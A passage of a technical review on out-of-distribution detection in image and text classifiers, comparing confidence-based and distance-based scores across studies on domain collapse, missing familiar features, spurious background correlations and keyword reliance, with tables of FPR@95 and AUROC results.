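| Withheld tissue types | 59.1% | 61.0% | 40.8% | 40.0% |

The 53% that the abstract of *Domain Feature Collapse* reports for MNIST is the average across all eight datasets. On MNIST alone, MSP has an FPR@95 of 38.2%.

Averaged over the eight datasets, both distance scores make far fewer errors than the logit-based scores on the same network. For textures, MSP is no better than chance at this threshold, while the Mahalanobis score wrongly flags only 13.2% of the tissue images. The representation therefore still held much domain information that MSP and energy did not capture, so much of the failure here comes from the last layer and the scores computed from it rather than from the encoder.

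Fano's inequality, which Yang and colleagues use to interpret their results, puts a number on this. For two equally common domains, it says that

H_b(e) ≥ 1 − I(d; h),

where d is the domain, e is the error rate in guessing it from h, and H_b(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. On textures, the Mahalanobis detector flags 13.2% of tissue images and misses 5% of textures, an average error of 9.1%. H_b(e) is then 0.44 bits, so the representation must hold at least 0.56 of the 1 bit that separates tissue from textures. Some of that may come from unusual class features, but by Yang and colleagues' own yardstick this network did not collapse completely.

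The logits still held some information that separated tissue from out-of-domain images. The average AUROC of MSP on the out-of-domain images was 0.909, compared with 0.963 for the Mahalanobis score. MSP usually ranked tissue above the other images, but enough of those images scored high that catching 95% of them meant flagging many tissue images too.

The order of the scores reverses on chest X-rays, where ReAct has an FPR@95 of 41.0% and MSP and energy have about 3% on the same network. Yang and colleagues cite ReAct's result as evidence that collapse affects nearby medical domains as well as distant ones. But the low error of MSP and energy shows that the logits do respond to X-rays, so ReAct's error must come from its clipping of activations rather than a lack of domain information.

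The results also depend on the network. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on the same colon images, MSP's FPR@95 on other domains was only 11.4%. On clothing, however, DINOv2 did worse than the ResNet, at 52.2% compared with 19.7%. All four cases used single-domain training, so that alone can't explain such large differences. The ResNet's results also varied by dataset, with an FPR@95 of 15.4% on butterflies, for example, and 76.6% on kidney tissue.

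### Weakened or erased

A follow-up by the same group, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), gives a less absolute account that fits these results better. Training concentrates the representation in the few directions that separate the classes and leaves only faint domain information in the others. The researchers measured this concentration with the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that the ID representations use. For a ResNet-50 trained on six colon tissue types, it was 5.2 out of a possible 2,048. In 38 of 40 training runs across eight datasets, out-of-domain images still had larger components outside the main directions than ID images did. Those components have little effect on the last layer's output, but the Mahalanobis score magnifies them.

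Across datasets, though, the severity of the concentration doesn't predict how badly MSP does. *Beyond the Class Subspace* classes six of its eight datasets as severely collapsed and two, rocks and waste, as mildly collapsed. Averaging its per-dataset results gives MSP an FPR@95 of 49.6% for the severe group and 53.0% for the mild one. Clothing, a severe case, has the lowest error of all eight, while the rocks dataset, with an effective rank of 308, has an FPR@95 of 71.3%.

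Low accuracy may be a simpler explanation for some of the worst results. The ResNet classified only 53% of food images and 67% of rock images correctly, and a classifier that is often wrong gives many ID images low confidence. MSP would flag those images as OOD even if the network had kept every domain feature. Low accuracy can't explain the colon results, where accuracy was 99.7%.

Another group's work supports the broader concern about narrow datasets, though not this particular mechanism. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on microscope images of tumours, videos of gallbladder surgery and brain scans. Detectors that lead on natural-image benchmarks were likely to be poor choices for the medical data. The shifts tested included a new scanner and surgical smoke, which a hospital's classifier is much more likely to face than handwritten digits.

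### Filtering by domain first

If training on one domain weakens domain features, a network that wasn't trained only on that domain should still have them. Yang and colleagues therefore add a filter before the ordinary detector.

1. Run the training images through the original DINOv2, without fine-tuning, and store the representations.
2. Compute each training image's distance to its 50th nearest neighbour, and set a threshold that 99% of the training images fall below.
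3. Flag any new image whose distance exceeds the threshold as out-of-domain.
4. Pass the remaining images to a second detector, which uses the classifier's own representation or logits.

On the colon ResNet, the filter reduced ReAct's out-of-domain FPR@95 from 61.2% to 0.7% and the nearest-neighbour score's from 13.2% to 0.2%. The table gives averages for the ResNet over all the datasets except rocks.

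| Detector | Withheld classes | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| ReAct | 71.9% | 47.7% |
| ReAct with filter | 72.3% | 4.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Mahalanobis with filter | 60.0% | 11.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Nearest neighbour with filter | 64.3% | 2.5% |
| Nearest neighbour on original DINOv2 alone | 79.7% | 0.9% |

One objection is that DINOv2 learned from such a wide range of images that it may already have seen pictures like the OOD inputs. Yang and colleagues included chest X-rays partly to address this, expecting both X-rays and colon slides to be unfamiliar to DINOv2. Its nearest-neighbour score separated them with an FPR@95 of 0.1%. This shows that the domain difference is easy to detect in a suitable representation, but not that the ResNet had discarded it, since a better representation would also help if the ResNet had represented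 the difference only weakly.

The filter worked badly on rocks. Some of the rock training images are far from typical, including a kitchen with a marble countertop labelled as marble. These outliers raised the distance threshold to about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue, and the filter then let many unrelated images through. FPR@95 with the nearest-neighbour score was 52.5%, only a little better than the 61.8% without the filter. Used alone, the nearest-neighbour score on the original DINOv2 had an FPR@95 of 6.6%, so the problem was the threshold rather than the representation. Setting the threshold at the 98th percentile instead of the 99th reduced the combined detector's FPR@95 to 27.9%, but the filter then rejects about 2% of ordinary images before they reach the second detector.

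By design, the filter does not detect new classes within the domain. A withheld type of colon tissue is still a stained slice, so it lies close to the training images in DINOv2's representation and passes to the second detector. That detector has only the features that separated the training classes, and the table shows almost no change in its error on withheld classes. The original DINOv2's features contain some information about tissue type, but how well they detect withheld types depends heavily on the score. For withheld colon tissue, the AUROC was 0.73 with the nearest-neighbour score and 0.29 with the Mahalanobis score, which usually rated the new types as more familiar than the known ones.

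*Beyond the Class Subspace* uses DINOv2 during training instead. While a ResNet-50 learns to classify, an extra branch learns to predict the part of DINOv2's representation that does not separate the classes, using the ResNet's representation as input. This trains the ResNet to keep features it does not need for predicting the labels. After training, the researchers discard the branch and DINOv2. Averaged over eight datasets, out-of-domain FPR@95 fell from 25.6% to 13.9% for the Mahalanobis score and from 51.3% to 42.2% for MSP. For MSP, it fell from 53.0% to 21.6% on colon tissue but rose from 19.7% to 53.7% on clothing. On withheld classes, FPR@95 for the Mahalanobis score fell from 70.1% to 59.1%, and Yang and colleagues describe detecting such classes as largely unsolved.

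## Why the detectors often work: the absence of familiar features

Detectors that use only a network's outputs do fairly well on common benchmarks, even though networks ignore much of what is in a picture. Pearce and colleagues gathered published results in which softmax confidence had an AUROC of roughly 0.75 to 0.99, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Methods designed to measure uncertainty typically added only 0.01 to 0.05. Most of these benchmarks take their OOD inputs from an unrelated dataset, such as house numbers for a network trained on CIFAR-10, and results on harder tests are lower. A likely reason for the detectors' success is that a network can ignore everything new in a picture and still respond when familiar features are missing.

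### What a low logit reflects

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that logit-based detectors succeed mainly because new objects lack familiar features, not because the network detects new ones. Suppose the "truck" logit is the sum of the activations of three units that respond to wheels, a cab and a cargo bed. A typical truck might activate them at 3, 2 and 2, for a logit of 7, while a teapot might activate them at 0.5, 0 and 0.2, for a logit of 0.7. The teapot's spout doesn't affect the logit because none of the three units responds to spouts.

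Real units are rarely this tidy, but the pattern is similar. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and treated the other four as new. On average, about ten units had activations above 1 for an image of a known class, compared with only about six for an image of a new class.

They then checked whether the missing activity came from the object or its background. They used PASCAL VOC, whose photographs come with an outline of each object. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including dogs, boats and trains, and held out seven others, including cats, buses and bottles. In photographs of the known classes, they blurred the object and left the background sharp. If blurring the object lowers a unit's activation, the unit must respond to something on the object.

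For each of 857 photographs of new objects, Dietterich and Guyer calculated how much each of four groups of units contributed to the drop in the top logit from its average for known objects of the predicted class. In the photograph with the lowest maximum logit, units that respond to the object and normally raise the logit accounted for 6.2 of the drop. The other three groups, which raise the logit when a feature is absent or count against the class, together accounted for 1.3. Across all the photographs, the first group accounted for almost all the variation.

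The same calculation explains why the detector missed some new objects. The photographs of new objects that it scored as most familiar contained the features the network responds to, and they activated these units more than the average known object did.

However, the grouping misses units that respond only to features the known class lacks. A unit that detects whiskers, for example, would not change when someone blurs a boat, so it would fall outside all four groups. The experiment shows that missing features lower the logit a great deal, but it is less able to rule out a contribution from new ones.

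### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer also tested predictions derived from the hypothesis. The first was that the maximum logit would detect new classes better than the Mahalanobis score, which uses every direction of the representation, including those that don't matter for the predicted class. The table gives the AUROC for classes held out from the same dataset. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

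| Dataset | Maximum logit | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet-1K, easier new classes | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet-1K, harder new classes | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

The gap is large on all five, but the Mahalanobis score did better than MSP on the colon-tissue network of Yang and colleagues.

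The second prediction was that hiding a known object would cause false alarms. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects but not the new ones, the AUROC of the maximum logit fell from 0.671 to 0.540. This result supports the hypothesis only weakly, since almost any detector would be less likely to score a heavily blurred dog as familiar.

The third, more informative prediction is that if detection depends on the features a network has learned for its known classes, a harder training task should improve detection by requiring more specific features. Dietterich and Guyer chose ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and ten as new. They trained one network on the ten known classes and another on those ten plus the remaining 80, then used each network to score images by the largest logit among the ten known classes. The extra classes raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. Many units also became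 more specialised. With the activation threshold set at the 60th percentile, every unit in the first network was active on at least 20% of known images, while five units in the second were active on 2% or less.

Some of that gain may simply come from the 80 extra classes probably including some similar to the new ones. The network had been trained to give inputs from those similar classes low logits for the known classes.

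### Length and angle

Pearce and colleagues explain the same effect by treating a trained network as a filter. Each filter in a convolutional layer responds most strongly when a patch of its input matches the filter's weights, and training tunes the later filters to patterns that distinguish the classes. An unrelated picture matches few of these patterns, so most activations are small. The patterns it does match rarely occur in the combination that a training class produces.

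Both effects appear in the softmax once each logit is written as a product of lengths and an angle. Let w_k be the last layer's weight vector for class k, and θ_k the angle between w_k and the representation h. Leaving out the constants added to each logit,

p(class k) = exp(‖w_k‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_k) / Σ_j exp(‖w_j‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_j),

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. Weak activations make h shorter. An unusual combination turns it away from the nearest weight vector, which lowers the largest cosine.

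For example, suppose a network has three classes whose weight vectors have length 1 and lie 120° apart in a plane. A typical training picture has a representation of length 6 that points along its class's weight vector, so its logits are 6, −3 and −3.

| Length of h | Angle to nearest weight vector | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0° | 0.9998 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 0° | 0.909 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 45° | 0.936 | 4.24 |
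| 2 | 45° | 0.693 | 1.41 |

Shortening h from length 6 to length 2 changes the logits exactly as a temperature of 3 would, but only for pictures that lack familiar features. Turning h by 45° brings it closer to a second class, so the gap between the top two logits shrinks.

A new feature that the last layer ignores changes the representation's length and its angles to the weight vectors, but these changes cancel in the logits. If the feature adds a component of length 8 at right angles to all three weight vectors, the length of the typical picture's representation grows from 6 to 10, its largest cosine falls from 1 to 0.6, and the top logit is still 10 × 0.6 = 6.

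A shorter representation lowers MSP for any arrangement of the weight vectors. A larger angle reliably lowers it only if the vectors are evenly spread, a case Pearce and colleagues prove for two, three and very large numbers of classes. If the vectors are unevenly spread, turning the representation away from the nearest one can raise confidence, as in their counterexample, where it rises from 0.665 to 0.700. In the trained networks they examined, the vectors were close to evenly spread, although those for related classes, such as dog breeds, were somewhat closer together.

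To test whether the arrangement of the last layer's vectors matters, the researchers fixed that layer and trained the rest of a small network on three classes of handwritten digits. They used pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST as OOD inputs. Accuracy was above 99% for every arrangement, but AUROC fell from 0.989 with evenly spread vectors to between 0.695 and 0.736 with three uneven arrangements. Two networks can therefore classify equally well but differ greatly in how well the detector picks up a missing feature.

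They also tested the filter idea almost literally. They reduced images of digits to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, trained a classifier on them, and fed it about 100 million random pixel patterns. The patterns it classified most confidently were noisy, but all had features that resembled those of the training digits. In another test, with digits and clothing, adding convolutional layers kept improving AUROC after accuracy had levelled off. Deeper layers respond to larger parts of an image, and an unrelated image is less likely to contain a whole familiar part than a familiar edge.

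### Drift towards a constant guess

If the representation carries less and less information about the input, the output approaches what the network would produce without that information. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that this output is often close to the best constant guess, the single output with the lowest average loss on the training data. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, that guess gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. On CIFAR-10 this is 10% for every class, so moving towards it lowers MSP.

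The experiments covered eight datasets of images and text, with shifts such as sketches in place of photographs and reviews by new customers. A simple classifier, trained to tell the shifted inputs from the training inputs, measured the size of each shift. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the networks' outputs generally were to the constant guess.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift through networks given rotated digits and noisy photographs. In later layers, the shifted activations aligned less with the main directions of the weight matrix, so multiplying by the weights gave smaller values, and this reduction grew from layer to layer. The biases, which are constants that each layer adds, then made up more of the result. When they replaced the activations near the end of the network with zeros, so that only the biases remained, the output was close to the constant guess.

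When networks predicted a number together with a variance, the predicted variance grew as the shift increased. A large variance is the best constant guess for such a network. This growth is evidence against the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink.

The drift can also make a network more cautious. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer: +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the constant guess is a reward of −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining. As they added noise to the pictures, the network abstained more often.

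There are reasons not to rely on this too heavily. For the Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that the network had misclassified, and misclassified inputs tend to get low confidence even without a shift. The trend also holds for dataset averages, so individual inputs can go against it. And a constant guess has low confidence only when no label dominates. If 95% of training scans are healthy, the constant guess is "healthy" with a probability of 0.95, and outputs that drift towards it could still have a high MSP.

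### Inputs that are magnified

A theorem about the same kind of network seems to imply the opposite. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number α brings the network's confidence as close to 1 as desired.

The proof relies on the shape of these networks. A network of rectified linear units divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it. As α grows, the input αx moves along a straight line and must eventually stay in a single region. There, the logit of class k is

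z_k = α(v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of every other class by a margin that grows in proportion to α. The only condition is that no two classes have the same v_k in that region.

Suppose the logit margin between two classes is 0.2α. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is then 0.55 at α = 1 and 0.9975 at α = 30. A temperature of 10 does not prevent this increase, because MSP still reaches 0.9975 at α = 300.

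The theorem and the drift are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Magnifying a picture strengthens the activations it already produces, which increases the norm of its representation, whereas replacing the picture with something unrelated usually results in a smaller norm.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have an upper limit, so they also tested the effect experimentally. They multiplied random noise images until each network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. Then they clipped the pixels back to the valid range. At least 98.7% of the clipped images still received more than 95% confidence. Valid images can therefore trigger the effect, although few photographs resemble high-contrast noise.

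### Where the remaining error comes from

Pearce and colleagues tried to measure how much of the detectors' error comes from the representation and how much from the softmax. They trained ResNet-18s from scratch on each of five datasets, using the other four as OOD inputs. Their softmax score was entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes. Entropy did slightly better than MSP, and its average AUROC was 0.884, which is 0.116 below a perfect score.

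Pearce and colleagues then fitted a Gaussian mixture, a probability model made of several bell-shaped clusters, to the training representations and scored each new input by the estimated density at its representation. This score can flag any input that lands away from the training data, whereas softmax confidence flags only inputs near a decision boundary. The density score's average AUROC was 0.926, a gain of 4.2 points over softmax confidence. They attribute the gain to avoiding two weaknesses of the softmax, which can be highly confident in regions with no training data and for which ambiguous training images make low confidence normal. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points, the gap to a perfect AUROC of 1, to feature overlap.

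| Training data | AUROC, softmax entropy | Points lost to extrapolation or ambiguity | Points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.963 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.887 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 0.909 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 0.884 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Overlap accounts for most of the loss on the three datasets of colour photographs but not on the two datasets of small greyscale pictures, a difference the average doesn't show.

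The division assumes that the mixture matches the true density of the training representations. Pearce and colleagues tried many versions and kept the one with the best AUROC, but some other score computed from the same representation might do better, though none could recover a difference that the representation has lost. So, apart from sampling error, unavoidable overlap explains at most 7.4 points, and the softmax accounts for at least 4.2. The softmax's share could equal or exceed the overlap's.

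The 7.4 points also don't measure the loss from ignored features, because some of the 4.2 points may come from them too. If the representation retains a feature but the last layer ignores it, the density score may detect the change, and the loss then counts among the 4.2 points.

Both kinds of loss nearly disappeared when a pretrained network was used on a different set of tasks. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained EfficientNet-B1 separately on satellite images, tissue slides, pets, flowers and bean leaves, each time using the other four datasets as OOD inputs. Average AUROC was 0.990 for MSP, 0.995 for entropy and 1.000, after rounding, for the density score. These are all far-OOD tasks, and the datasets and architecture changed along with the pretraining, so the improvement can't be attributed to pretraining alone. Pretraining also doesn't guarantee good detection, since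 the colon-tissue ResNet-50 of Yang and colleagues was pretrained on ImageNet too, and its MSP still made many errors on other domains.

### Familiar features in unfamiliar pictures

Dietterich and Guyer point out that a detector relying on missing features can fail when a new object appears beside a familiar one. If the teapot stands on the bonnet of a truck, the wheels, cab and cargo bed are still visible, so the "truck" logit can stay at 7. They did not test this case, but they suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately.

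The familiar features need not belong to a recognisable object. Hein and colleagues altered noise images, within a fixed limit per pixel, to make a CIFAR-10 network as confident as possible. The altered images looked nothing like the training pictures, but the network was almost always more confident on them than on real photographs. AUROC fell from 0.827 for the original noise to 0.035. Kang and colleagues found a milder effect in a network that estimates age from faces. Blurring the faces moved its outputs towards the constant guess, but speckled noise moved them away from it and raised the predicted ages. Kang's team suspects the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

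A single training class can cause the problem. Pearce and colleagues found that a network trained on three clothing classes, including ankle boots, consistently classified handwritten digits as ankle boots with high confidence. New classes that closely resemble known ones carry a similar risk, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap".

Ignoring features can therefore help a detector when a shifted input lacks the feature the network relies on, but can make it fail when the input has that feature. In both cases, nothing else in the picture changes the network's confidence. The colour network's MSP, for example, was low for the grey circle but not for the red square. Benchmarks built from unrelated datasets contain many more cases like the grey circle than like the red square.

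## Shifted inputs that keep the feature the network relies on

A photograph of an empty lake is a harder test for a bird classifier than a picture of a house number. If most waterbirds in the training set appeared on water, the classifier may have learned to use water as evidence of a waterbird, and the lake provides that evidence even though there is no bird. Like the red square, the photograph would then differ from the training images but still contain the feature the network relies on.

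### Empty scenes and bald men

*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) treats every input as a combination of invariant and environmental features. Invariant features, such as a bird's beak and claws, are essential to the label. Environmental features, such as the background, are not essential but may correlate with the label during training. OOD inputs have none of the training classes' invariant features, and the paper calls them spurious if their environment is familiar from training and non-spurious if it is not.

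Their main experiment uses Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They trained ResNet-18s on three versions, with 50%, 70% or 90% of the birds on the matching background. At 50%, the background carries no information about the type of bird. The spurious OOD inputs were photographs of land and water from the Places collection. The non-spurious ones came from three collections, one of house numbers and two of unrelated scenes. The table gives results for the energy score, and the non-spurious results are averages over the three collections.

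| Birds on matching background | FPR@95, spurious | FPR@95, non-spurious | AUROC, spurious | AUROC, non-spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% | 0.885 | 0.928 |
| 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% | 0.810 | 0.925 |
| 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% | 0.798 | 0.868 |

Detection got worse as the correlation strengthened, but the correlation accounts for only part of the error on empty scenes. The detector already accepted 60% of them when the background did not help predict the label. The increase to 74% is uncertain because FPR@95 had a standard deviation of 12 to 13 points across only four training runs. The error on non-spurious inputs rose more, by 32 points, although they had no familiar background to mislead the network.

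Ming and colleagues found a similar gap with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained a network to distinguish grey hair from other hair, using a training set where about 83% of the grey-haired people were men. The spurious OOD inputs were bald men, who have no hair colour to classify. The energy-score detector accepted 71.3% of them as in-distribution, compared with 13.9% of the non-spurious inputs.

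The networks usually predicted the class associated with the correlated feature. On average, they classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds, 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds and 86.5% of the bald men as grey-haired. The water and land scenes contained no birds, so the background was the only relevant evidence, and these results don't show that the networks ignored birds.

### How an empty lake can outscore a bird

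Ming and colleagues also prove that a classifier that uses the background can be as confident as one likes about an input with no relevant object. In their model, there are two classes, and the features of each class are normally distributed around a mean. If the classes are equally common, the probability of "waterbird" is

p(waterbird | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + s))),

where b is the evidence from the invariant features and s is the evidence from the background. A new object whose features lie at right angles to the direction that separates the two kinds of bird contributes b = 0, so the background alone determines the confidence. To reach a confidence of 0.99, the background has to supply s = log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6.

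The theorem applies even to a classifier whose weights are optimal in every training environment, because some combination of background features can predict the label equally well in all of them. But it proves only that such inputs exist. An ordinary waterbird on water has evidence from both the bird and the background, so it should usually score higher than an empty lake.

Birds on the wrong background cause the difficulty. In an invented example, one network gets 3 units of evidence from the bird and 3 from the background, while another gets 5 and 1.

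| Picture | MSP, equal reliance | MSP, mostly the bird |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.9975 | 0.9975 |
| Empty water | 0.953 | 0.731 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.5 | 0.982 |

Suppose 90% of the ID inputs have the matching background. For the network that relies equally on bird and background, empty scenes score below those birds and above the other 10%, so AUROC is 0.90. But a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs must accept some birds on the wrong background. Every empty scene scores higher than these birds and is also accepted, so FPR@95 is 100%. A detector can therefore fail badly at this threshold even though the network relies on the bird as much as on the background. For the network that relies mostly on the bird, the scores separate ID inputs from empty scenes perfectly.

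*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same reversal with points in a plane. In this example, a biased decision boundary gives an OOD point high softmax confidence and an unusual ID point low confidence.

### Output scores and representation scores

A score computed from the representation could avoid this problem if the representation still shows that the bird is missing. Ming and colleagues compared several scores on networks trained with a strong correlation. The table gives FPR@95 for three of them, first on spurious OOD inputs and then on non-spurious ones.

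| Training data | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 43.0% / 3.2% | 30.5% / 7.7% | 15.0% / 0.04% |
| Waterbirds | 74.7% / 47.5% | 74.2% / 37.4% | 69.4% / 0.8% |
| CelebA | 83.7% / 22.6% | 71.3% / 13.9% | 78.8% / 2.3% |

The Mahalanobis score, which measures distances to the class means, detected non-spurious inputs almost perfectly. On spurious inputs, it improved detection a lot for digits but little for birds, and it did worse than the energy score for faces. In a plot of the representations, the bald men lay between the two hair-colour clusters and partly overlapped them.

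Zhang and Ranganath (2023) note in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* that these distance scores combine features from all the network's layers, which requires tuning on some OOD examples. They repeated the comparison using only the last hidden layer. MSP again got worse as the correlation strengthened, and its AUROC was sometimes at or below chance. The Mahalanobis score was more stable but still poor, and on Waterbirds it could do worse than the output-based scores even when the correlation was strong. They also warn that results on Waterbirds depend on the random seed used to generate the images.

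Zohrabi and colleagues extended the test to five datasets and eleven existing detectors. UrbanCars pairs city and country cars with matching backgrounds and objects, and its OOD inputs contain no car. Animals MetaCoCo has 24 known animals and two withheld ones photographed in similar settings. The last OOD set, Spurious ImageNet, contains real photographs of things like bird feeders and graffiti that networks consistently mistake for an ImageNet class. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-50.

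| Training data | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.623 | 0.620 | 0.902 | 0.986 |
| CelebA | 0.460 | 0.454 | 0.578 | 0.545 |
| UrbanCars | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.918 | 0.911 |
| Animals MetaCoCo | 0.797 | 0.799 | 0.629 | 0.797 |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 0.831 | 0.806 | 0.584 | 0.774 |

On UrbanCars, MSP usually scored pictures of a street or field without a car as more familiar than pictures with one. The distance scores show that the representation clearly encoded the difference. No score detected bald men well. On the two datasets with many classes, MSP did as well as or better than both distance scores. On Spurious ImageNet, a detector with an AUROC of 0.831 still accepted 74.1% of the OOD pictures at the usual threshold.

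Zohrabi and colleagues represent each class by a few average representations, called prototypes. To find out how much the softmax itself contributes, they computed two scores from the same distances to these prototypes. One was the distance to the nearest prototype, and the other passed all the distances through a softmax. The softmax score did much worse on the datasets with two classes and only somewhat worse on those with many. Since the representations and prototypes were identical, the drop in performance must come from turning distances into relative scores for the classes. For example, an empty scene can be far from both kinds of bird and still be clearly closer to one.

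Fine-tuning may explain why the two groups disagree about distance scores on Waterbirds. Zohrabi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a pretrained network on the birds generally made detection worse, especially for scores computed from the representation. Increasing the share of matching backgrounds from 50% to 90% mainly hurt the output-based scores. So training on a narrow task can make shifted inputs harder to detect from the representation, even when the background doesn't predict the label.

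### Breaking the correlation during training

Zhang and Ranganath call a property such as the background a nuisance, and they call OOD inputs "shared-nuisance" when that property is familiar from training. They argue that such inputs are the usual case in practice. For example, a factory wants to find defective products on its own floor, not working products somewhere else.

They explain the failures of the two kinds of score differently. Output-based scores fail because the output depends mainly on the familiar property, as with the red square. A distance score can fail even when the representation contains enough information to recognise the new object, because there is no way to tell in advance which few directions the detector has to model accurately.

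For output-based scores, their remedy is to weight each training example by

w = p(y) / p(y | z),

where y is the label and z is the nuisance. Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common and 90% have the matching background. A waterbird on water gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Waterbirds on water make up 45% of the training set and waterbirds on land 5%, so after weighting each group counts for 25%. The background no longer predicts the bird.

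For representation-based scores, the method adds a penalty on the mutual information between the nuisance and the pair (h, y), where h is the representation. The penalty rises when the representation reveals the background, either across the whole dataset or within one class. Both parts of the method come from nuisance-randomised distillation, which is designed to keep classifiers accurate when the relationship between nuisance and label changes.

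An example from the paper shows why the condition about single classes matters. Let y and z each be spread evenly between 0 and 1 for ID inputs, and let y lie between −1 and 0 for OOD inputs. Suppose h is y + z, minus 1 whenever the sum exceeds 1. Over all ID inputs, h is then spread evenly between 0 and 1 and is independent of z. But for OOD inputs, h ranges from −1 to 1, and half of its values fall in the ID range. The representation h = y would have separated the groups perfectly. For any fixed y, the first representation determines z, so the penalty discourages it.

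The penalty also has to use the weighted data. In the original data, a representation that identifies the bird also helps predict the background, so penalizing dependence between the representation and the background would push the network to discard information about the bird.

On Waterbirds with 70% matching backgrounds, weighting raised the energy score's AUROC from 0.821 to 0.869, each with a standard error of about 0.016. This closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. Ming and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.885 with networks trained on uncorrelated backgrounds, so much of the remaining gap probably has little to do with the correlation. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained their networks separately.

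Ming and colleagues had already tried five training methods designed to make classifiers generalise to new environments. These methods gave AUROCs between 0.811 and 0.829, compared with 0.810 for ordinary training. Zhang and Ranganath attribute the lack of improvement partly to how the experiment defined the environments. If one environment contains only water and another only land, a network trained to predict well in each can do so without learning to ignore the difference between them.

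Adding the penalty generally improved the Mahalanobis score, but not on coloured digits, and the results on CelebA with a 90% correlation varied too much to be clear. Weighting and the penalty each had to be paired with the right kind of score, since swapping them gave no consistent benefit. Even with the penalty, the representation held some information about the nuisance.

The method requires someone to identify the nuisance beforehand, but it doesn't always need nuisance labels. On Waterbirds, using the outer border of each picture as a stand-in for the background worked about as well as using the true background label.

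### Keywords in text

A text classifier can similarly rely on a keyword. In *MASKER*, Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020) describe a topic classifier that has learned to recognise articles about the company Apple by the word "apple". It may then accept "I ate an apple this morning". In a collection of Amazon reviews, they found that reviews from withheld product classes often contained the keywords of known classes. For instance, reviews of car products shared many keywords with reviews of irons.

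They fine-tuned language models with two additional objectives. In one, the model had to reconstruct hidden keywords from the surrounding words. In the other, it had to give every class equal probability when most of the words other than keywords were missing. The keywords were the words that received the most attention in an ordinarily trained classifier.

With a quarter of the Amazon classes as ID and the rest as OOD, AUROC for the language model BERT rose from 0.806 to 0.855, and classification accuracy stayed at about 85%. Applying either objective to randomly chosen words gave an AUROC of at most 0.815, so most of the gain came from choosing the right words. For a BERT classifier trained on newsgroup posts, AUROC rose from 0.870 to 0.986 when the OOD texts were film-review sentences, but only from 0.854 to 0.870 when they were Amazon reviews.

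These results are evidence that relying on keywords hurts detection, although the second objective also directly trains the model to be unsure about incomplete texts. Li, Larson and Leach (2024) study a related problem in classifiers that identify what a user is asking for. In *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification*, they use ChatGPT to write unsupported requests that share features with supported ones.

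### The Invisible Gorilla Effect

In the experiments on birds and faces, the object to be classified was missing, so a detector could at least react to its absence. Anthony and colleagues tested detectors on inputs that keep the object and add something else. They trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using 25,266 photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts, then tested 40 detection methods on photographs with ink or charts. They labelled each artefact as similar or dissimilar to a lesion by comparing their average colours. Red ink counted as similar, for example, and green, purple and black ink as dissimilar.

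Most methods detected an artefact better when its colour resembled the lesion's. Anthony and colleagues named this the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after a psychology experiment in which many people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

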